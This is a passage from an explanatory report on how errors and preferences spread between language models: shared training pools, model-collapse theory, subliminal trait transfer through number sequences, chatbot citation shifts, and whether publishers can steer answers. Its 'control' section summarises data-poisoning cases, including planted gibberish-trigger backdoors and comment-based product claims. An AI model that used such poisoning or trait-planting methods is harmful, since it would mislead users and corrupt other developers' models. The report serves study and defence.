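Models from different developers can also come to share errors by training on each other's outputs. Vu and colleagues tested this with pairs of small language models. In each pair, one model trained on science questions, the other trained on school mathematics problems, and both trained on the same public collection of books. In each round, the models wrote new text, the researchers pooled it, and both models then trained on a mixture of the pooled text and their original data.

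The table gives the loss for a pair of Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion parameters, before and after 15 rounds (lower is better).

| Share of training text from the pool | Science model on science | Maths model on maths | Science model on maths | Maths model on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rounds | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| None | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Half | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
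| All | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

When half the text came from the pool, each model improved on the other's subject and lost little on its own. Their outputs also became more similar in meaning, with cosine similarity rising from 0.73 to 0.88 on the science questions and from 0.50 to 0.64 on the public books. Similarity on the books also reached 0.59 when the models never saw each other's text, so shared human data accounted for much of that change.

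This experiment made it easy for knowledge to pass between the models, because the prompts for the new text came from their private datasets. Vu and colleagues did not measure factual errors, but a mistake in one developer's private data could presumably spread the same way the mathematics did.

If exchanging outputs makes models alike, starting with different models may help. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round of training, they pooled the copies' outputs, shuffled them and redistributed them for the next round. They scored each group by its average perplexity on real text over all the rounds so far.

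A single model did best only over the first two or three rounds. Over ten rounds, a group of four did best, although each model had a quarter of the data. The group of 16 began badly and improved. With a larger model of 350 million parameters, a group of 16 did best over ten rounds, because the single model got worse faster. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round narrowed the differences but left the pattern much the same.

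Hodel and West suggest that a model can learn more from another model's text than from its own output. Smaller datasets may also have helped, since each model in a large group trained on less bad text, though further tests indicated that this was not the whole explanation. Their measure of diversity is the number of models, so it doesn't measure whether the models become more similar. Perplexity also can't show whether a group of models makes fewer false statements.

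In practice, models don't all learn from one common pool of data. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) draw each model as a point, with an arrow from one model to another whenever the second trains on the first's output. Sources of human data and models that nobody updates have arrows going out but none coming in, and Wu and colleagues call both stable. They say a model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

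For linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, they proved that the arrows alone determine which models collapse. A group of models that learn only from one another, with no path leading in from a stable source, will collapse. So will any model that learns from that group, directly or through others. All other models do not collapse, even if they train entirely on synthetic text.

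A model can collapse even if most of its training data comes from people. Suppose the squared error of a closed group of models grows by v every round, and another model takes 90% of its data from people and 10% from the group. This model inherits about a tenth of the group's error, so its squared error grows by about 0.01v a round. Its squared error grows without limit but takes about 100 rounds to reach v.

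Adding a single link, where one model trains on another's output, can also change the outcome for every model in a network. In one example, four models learn from a fixed base model and none collapses. If the base model starts training on the output of one of the four, those two form a closed loop, and all five models collapse.

The theorem is reassuring about the current web, because no closed group exists if every developer keeps a fixed share of human text in every round. But it assumes that human data are correct and that the truth never changes. A model that nobody updates counts as stable even if it gives the wrong date for the bridge, and models that learn from it can learn the same wrong date.

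### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Filtering out false statements may not stop everything that one model can pass to another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. In the main experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), researchers prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also developed a preference for owls. This worked mainly when the teacher and student had the same base model, meaning they started from the same parameters.

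Blank and colleagues offer an explanation for this condition. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same parameters can imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also makes it favour owls. In a different model, the same change in the numbers needn't correspond to owls. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference.

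A shared base model helps a great deal but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models with public training histories to vary how closely teachers and students were related. They counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in points |
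|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, but disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters. Tang and colleagues did produce it while training all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model, so it can occur without LoRA. Nief and colleagues also found that the preference usually faded when the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) differed between training and testing.

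Traits can also weaken over successive models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of ten student models, each on numbers generated by the model before it. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the first student in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth student never mentioned owls, although its activations still showed traces of the preference. These figures are averages across three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers.

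Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from one model to another, even when the text contradicts that trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that training a model on faithful paraphrases by a model biased toward dolphins raised its preference for them by 19.1 points when the text was about something else, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. Filtering the text by meaning would give no grounds for rejecting either set of paraphrases.

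These experiments concern preferences, mostly for animals, and a particular fact probably could not spread this way. Blank and colleagues found that a trait transferred only if shifting the model's activations in a particular direction could produce it. A model probably has no such direction for the opening date of one bridge. A general slant, for example towards a brand or a country, seems more likely to spread, and companies that build products on the same open model would be the most exposed to it.

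### Sources that change without an attacker

Many systems can also make errors at the same time when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026), an essay for the legal and policy site Lawfare, describes how companies' routine decisions change what chatbots read. The analytics company Promptwatch reported that Reddit supplied an average 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's searches between 18 July and 7 August 2026, but only 0.52% between 14 and 17 August, a fall of 86%. The decline began on the day ChatGPT changed how it turns questions into search queries, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that change was the cause.

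Reddit's share had also dropped in September 2025, from roughly 10% to around 2%. One explanation was that Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. The marketing company Semrush doubted that this could account for the whole drop and suggested that ChatGPT may have rebalanced its sources. If Google's change explains even part of the drop, one company's decision altered which sources another company's chatbot cited. Any other chatbot that relied on the same results would have been affected too.

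Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by xAI's model, shows how an outdated source can spread its errors. Klonick and DiResta report that it appeared not to have updated any article since 24 April 2026, and that more than 13,000 suggested corrections awaited review. In August it still listed the actor Vincent Pastore as alive. Yet one independent analysis estimated that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times, with ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode citing it most often. An encyclopaedia that is no longer updated becomes less accurate as the world changes, even though Wu and colleagues would count it as a stable source.

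When only one company has access to a data source, errors from it are less likely to spread across many companies' models. In August 2026 Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal records, including about 100 million emails, for $10 million. The sale was not yet final when Klonick and DiResta wrote. If only Google trains on these records, any errors its models learn from them about how companies work will at first be confined to those models. But outsiders will find it harder to trace the errors because they can't read the emails.

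### What control would require

The worry that publishers can "control" what models present as true is a stronger claim than that they can influence it. To control an answer, a publisher would need to get text into the model's training data or search results, and that text would have to produce the intended effect. The effect would have to last when the developer retrains the model or updates the search system. The publisher would also need to face little competing text from others. The table scores the known cases on these four tests.

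| Case | Reach | Predictable effect | Persistence | Weak competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product claims in reader comments | Low, at about 0.13% of crawled pages | Partly | Weak in the larger models tested | Rarely, for well-known brands |
| 250 documents that plant a gibberish trigger | Not tested | Yes | Not tested for gibberish; a similar backdoor faded slowly | Yes, since nobody else uses the trigger |
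| The invented hot-dog contest | High, within a day | Yes | Only while search engines rank the page | Yes |
| The Pravda network | Some chatbots | No | Unknown | Only in data voids |
| An animal preference passed on through numbers | Mainly models with the same base | Partly | Weakens over generations | Not tested for numbers; opposing text made little difference in paraphrases |

Subliminal learning is rated only "partly" predictable because passing on one trait may also pass on others. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often became more likely to express related traits as well as the teacher's own. Someone who tried to spread a preference this way might not get exactly the result they wanted.

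The hot-dog page came closest to controlling models' answers, but on a subject that nobody else had written about. A source rarely has both wide reach and weak competition on a subject that matters to many people, because such subjects attract other publishers. A shop that has just closed or a disease with a new name can be an exception for a while. Publishers therefore seem able to steer answers to some neglected questions, but these cases don't show that they control what models say in general.

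Developers do much better on these tests than attackers. Graf and colleagues note that an attacker has little or no direct control over which websites accept comments, what the crawler saves or what the filters remove. A developer chooses the crawl and the filters, can measure their effect before release and can reverse its decisions. Someone who spent months planting comments on Reddit to influence ChatGPT could have lost most of their influence on it within a week in August 2026, without knowing why.

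Even developers don't have complete control, because they can't read trillions of tokens and the same training can produce abilities that come and go, as repeated tests of Olmo 3 showed. A developer's choices directly affect only its own models, whereas one page in Common Crawl can reach several companies. The page's publisher has less influence than a developer, but that influence may spread more widely.

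### Whether a planted claim has gone round the loop

A publisher who plants a claim would gain more if models also spread it. For that to happen, a chatbot would have to repeat the claim in an answer, people would have to put that answer on new pages, and a later model would have to learn the claim from those pages. The hot-dog test showed that a planted claim can reach chatbots' answers, and model-written text is common on the web. But none of the cases described here follows one planted claim through all three steps.

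Grokipedia is the closest example, because a model wrote it and other companies' chatbots cite it. However, the known citations come from searches, so they don't show that later models learned Grokipedia's errors in training. Also, the errors Klonick and DiResta describe are outdated facts that nobody planted.

Researchers could look for a complete loop by planting a harmless claim about an invented name, searching successive crawls for pages that repeat it, and asking a later model about it with search switched off. They would have to keep the original page out of that model's training data to show that it had learned the claim from another model's text. Watermarks might also help. Vo and colleagues cite work in which a statistical pattern added to one model's output left a detectable trace in a second model trained on it. Such a trace would show that the second model had learned from the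 first model's text, but not which claims it had picked up.

A rough calculation shows when such a loop would matter. Suppose each page that states a claim leads, through chatbots' answers, to an average of r new pages that repeat it. If r is below 1, one planted page produces this many pages in the end, including itself:

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

That is two pages if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the expected number keeps growing until something, such as a correction, lowers r. For the bridge, r is probably close to zero, because few people ask when it opened and even fewer publish the answer. It would be highest for a question that many people ask and write about but few reliable pages answer. Even then, r would fall as accurate pages appeared and chatbots began to cite them.
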